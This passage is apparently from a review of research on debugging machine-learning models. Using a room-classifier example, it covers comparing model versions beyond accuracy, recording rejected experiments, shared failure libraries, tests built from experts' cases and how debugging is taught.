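Later evidence supports the Delft study's inference that teams need to compare versions. *Talaria* (2024) describes a tool that helps practitioners make models run more efficiently. The tool displayed one model at a time, but its logs showed that people sometimes submitted several versions at once to compare them. In interviews, users said they wanted to make comparisons, such as between an optimised model and the original. The researchers added a prototype view of the differences after they had finished analysing the study, so the study doesn't show how well the view works.

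Comparing total accuracy isn't enough, because two versions of a model can make different mistakes. For example, the old and new room classifiers could get different images wrong when tested on the same 200.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 87%. The new version corrects 14 mistakes but makes 10 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur about 54% of the time, so the gain may be due to chance.

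The new mistakes may also be worse than the corrected ones. In the previous section, calling a kitchen a bedroom had a weight of 5 and a minor confusion had a weight of 1. If all 14 corrected mistakes were minor, and the 10 new ones were 8 kitchens called bedrooms and 2 minor confusions, the new version would subtract 14 from the weighted total but add 8 × 5 + 2 = 42. The team would then do better to keep the old version, despite its lower accuracy.

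*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents SetMLVis, a tool for this kind of comparison that shows how the results of several object detectors overlap. In a user study, people did better on comparison tasks with SetMLVis than with more traditional charts, and it reduced their mental workload. A team would still have to judge which differences matter to its users.

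Four people tried another visual debugging system, *iNNspector* (2024), on models that the researchers supplied for each task. Three had several years' experience with deep learning. Two had also taken part in the study that defined the system's requirements, so it may have suited them better than it would suit other engineers.

A comparison of model versions should also cover the features each one relies on, which accuracy and speed don't measure. For the room classifier, the team could keep the pictures with covered televisions and test every new version on them.

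### Records and a shared library

Participants in Delft asked what processing the intern had applied to the images. An engineer could find this out from the code, but a written description would be quicker to read. Few participants used documentation for anything except tracking model versions. Balayn and colleagues recommend that teams also record the models they didn't release, the experiments they ran and why they chose them.

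The reasons are especially important. Suppose the intern had masked the cats in dining-room pictures, then removed the masks because the model had started using them to recognise dining rooms. The saved code would show that someone had tried masking and stopped, but not why, so a new engineer might try it again.

Software can record some of this automatically. Yuan and colleagues' tool keeps a history of the groups an engineer has examined. Because the sessions were short, only two of the six engineers went back to it. The history doesn't record why an engineer rejected an idea, so the engineer has to write that down.

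Balayn and colleagues also propose an open library where practitioners share failures, methods, tools and rules of thumb, with both general advice and advice for particular kinds of product. Participants often drew on similar cases they had seen before, and a library would give beginners access to other people's cases, though nobody in the interviews appears to have asked for one.

*Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) leaves it to future work to match the checks available in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, to the faults each check can detect. Collections of code faults already provide part of what this matching needs. The paper points to a 2020 classification of deep-learning faults by Humbatova and colleagues, and to Defects4ML, a dataset of faults that Morovati and colleagues published in 2023. Both include data of the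 wrong type or shape, outdated library functions and missing graphics processors. Existing notebook checks catch some of these faults.

A library of design faults would be harder to build than one of outdated functions, where each entry can name the replacement, because a model can mislabel a kitchen for many reasons. In a survey of 31 people, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) found that the fixes people proposed depended heavily on what they thought had caused the error. Some would correct the labels, while others would collect more data of any kind or change the architecture.

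Each entry should therefore explain how to distinguish the possible causes. For kitchens labelled as dining rooms, it could list stools, visible dining tables and poor lighting as possible causes, then describe how to test each one by covering the stools or tables or brightening the picture. It could also warn about the side effects of each remedy. Hospitals and companies with confidential data often couldn't share their images, so they might need to provide a public example with the same fault.

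### Reaching people who know the subject

Balayn and colleagues suggest tools that let subject experts answer remotely when they have time, and a common vocabulary for describing which features matter. They also suggest that experts contribute difficult cases to a library of tests, an idea researchers have explored in medicine.

A test library would reduce meetings with experts, since the team could reuse an expert's judgement on a case for every later version of the model. For the room classifier, someone who teaches blind people to find their way around could specify that the app must never call a kitchen with a hot hob a bedroom. The team could collect photographs of such kitchens once and test each new model on them.

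The focus groups by Leest and colleagues suggest that teams often leave such knowledge unwritten, at least outside vision. In five of the seven sessions, teams relied on colleagues or other stakeholders to judge whether the output was correct. Teams in two sessions wanted to turn this knowledge into scenarios that describe how the model should behave. They would have to choose which cases to include, because they could not cover them all.

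Experts and developers may also disagree about what counts as correct. Some data scientists in the focus groups were satisfied if a model's predictions matched how often an event occurred in the population. Business staff judged the same model by whether it triggered the number of actions they wanted. A common vocabulary would help them notice this disagreement, but they would still have to settle it.

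### Learning to handle failures

The courses Delft participants had taken did not teach a process for handling failures. One participant's deep-learning course and vision projects covered basic tools and common libraries. Participant 15 said, "I never learned computer vision in school."

Experience from other fields can fill part of the gap. Participant 9 knew from working with tabular data that one can add rows or columns, and guessed that the equivalents for images were augmentation and features for specific objects. The comparison is useful but risky, because a flipped photograph of a living room still shows the same room and television, while a new row usually describes a new case.

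Interviewees in the later study *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* stated the need for training, which Balayn and colleagues had inferred. One complained that tutorials teach people to build models but "none explain what might go wrong and how to debug it". The interviewees also criticised tutorials for using clean datasets, because real data are much messier.

Student projects show some of the same gaps. *Navigating Pitfalls* (2025) cites interviews in which teachers found that students struggle most when they have to combine what they have learned into a working system. It also cites two studies of common student mistakes, which include misusing the test data and not tuning systematically. If students choose between ten models by their test scores, the highest score is probably too high, because luck partly determined which model came first.

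Some courses now include debugging. *TinyTorch* (2026), a course in which students build a machine-learning system, advises teaching assistants to plant faults in their own code to learn what the errors look like. It also advises them to help students with structured questions instead of giving them the answer. Its list of common errors consists mainly of code faults, such as arrays with the wrong shape, so students could complete the course without seeing a model that gives the right answer for a bad reason.

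*Who's the Leader?* lists three abilities that people need for debugging machine learning: diagnosing the cause, identifying possible solutions and checking that performance has improved. Students could practise all three on the Delft scenario. Given the web images and a trained model, they would have to trace the failure to the television, choose a correction and test it on withheld photographs of ordinary homes.
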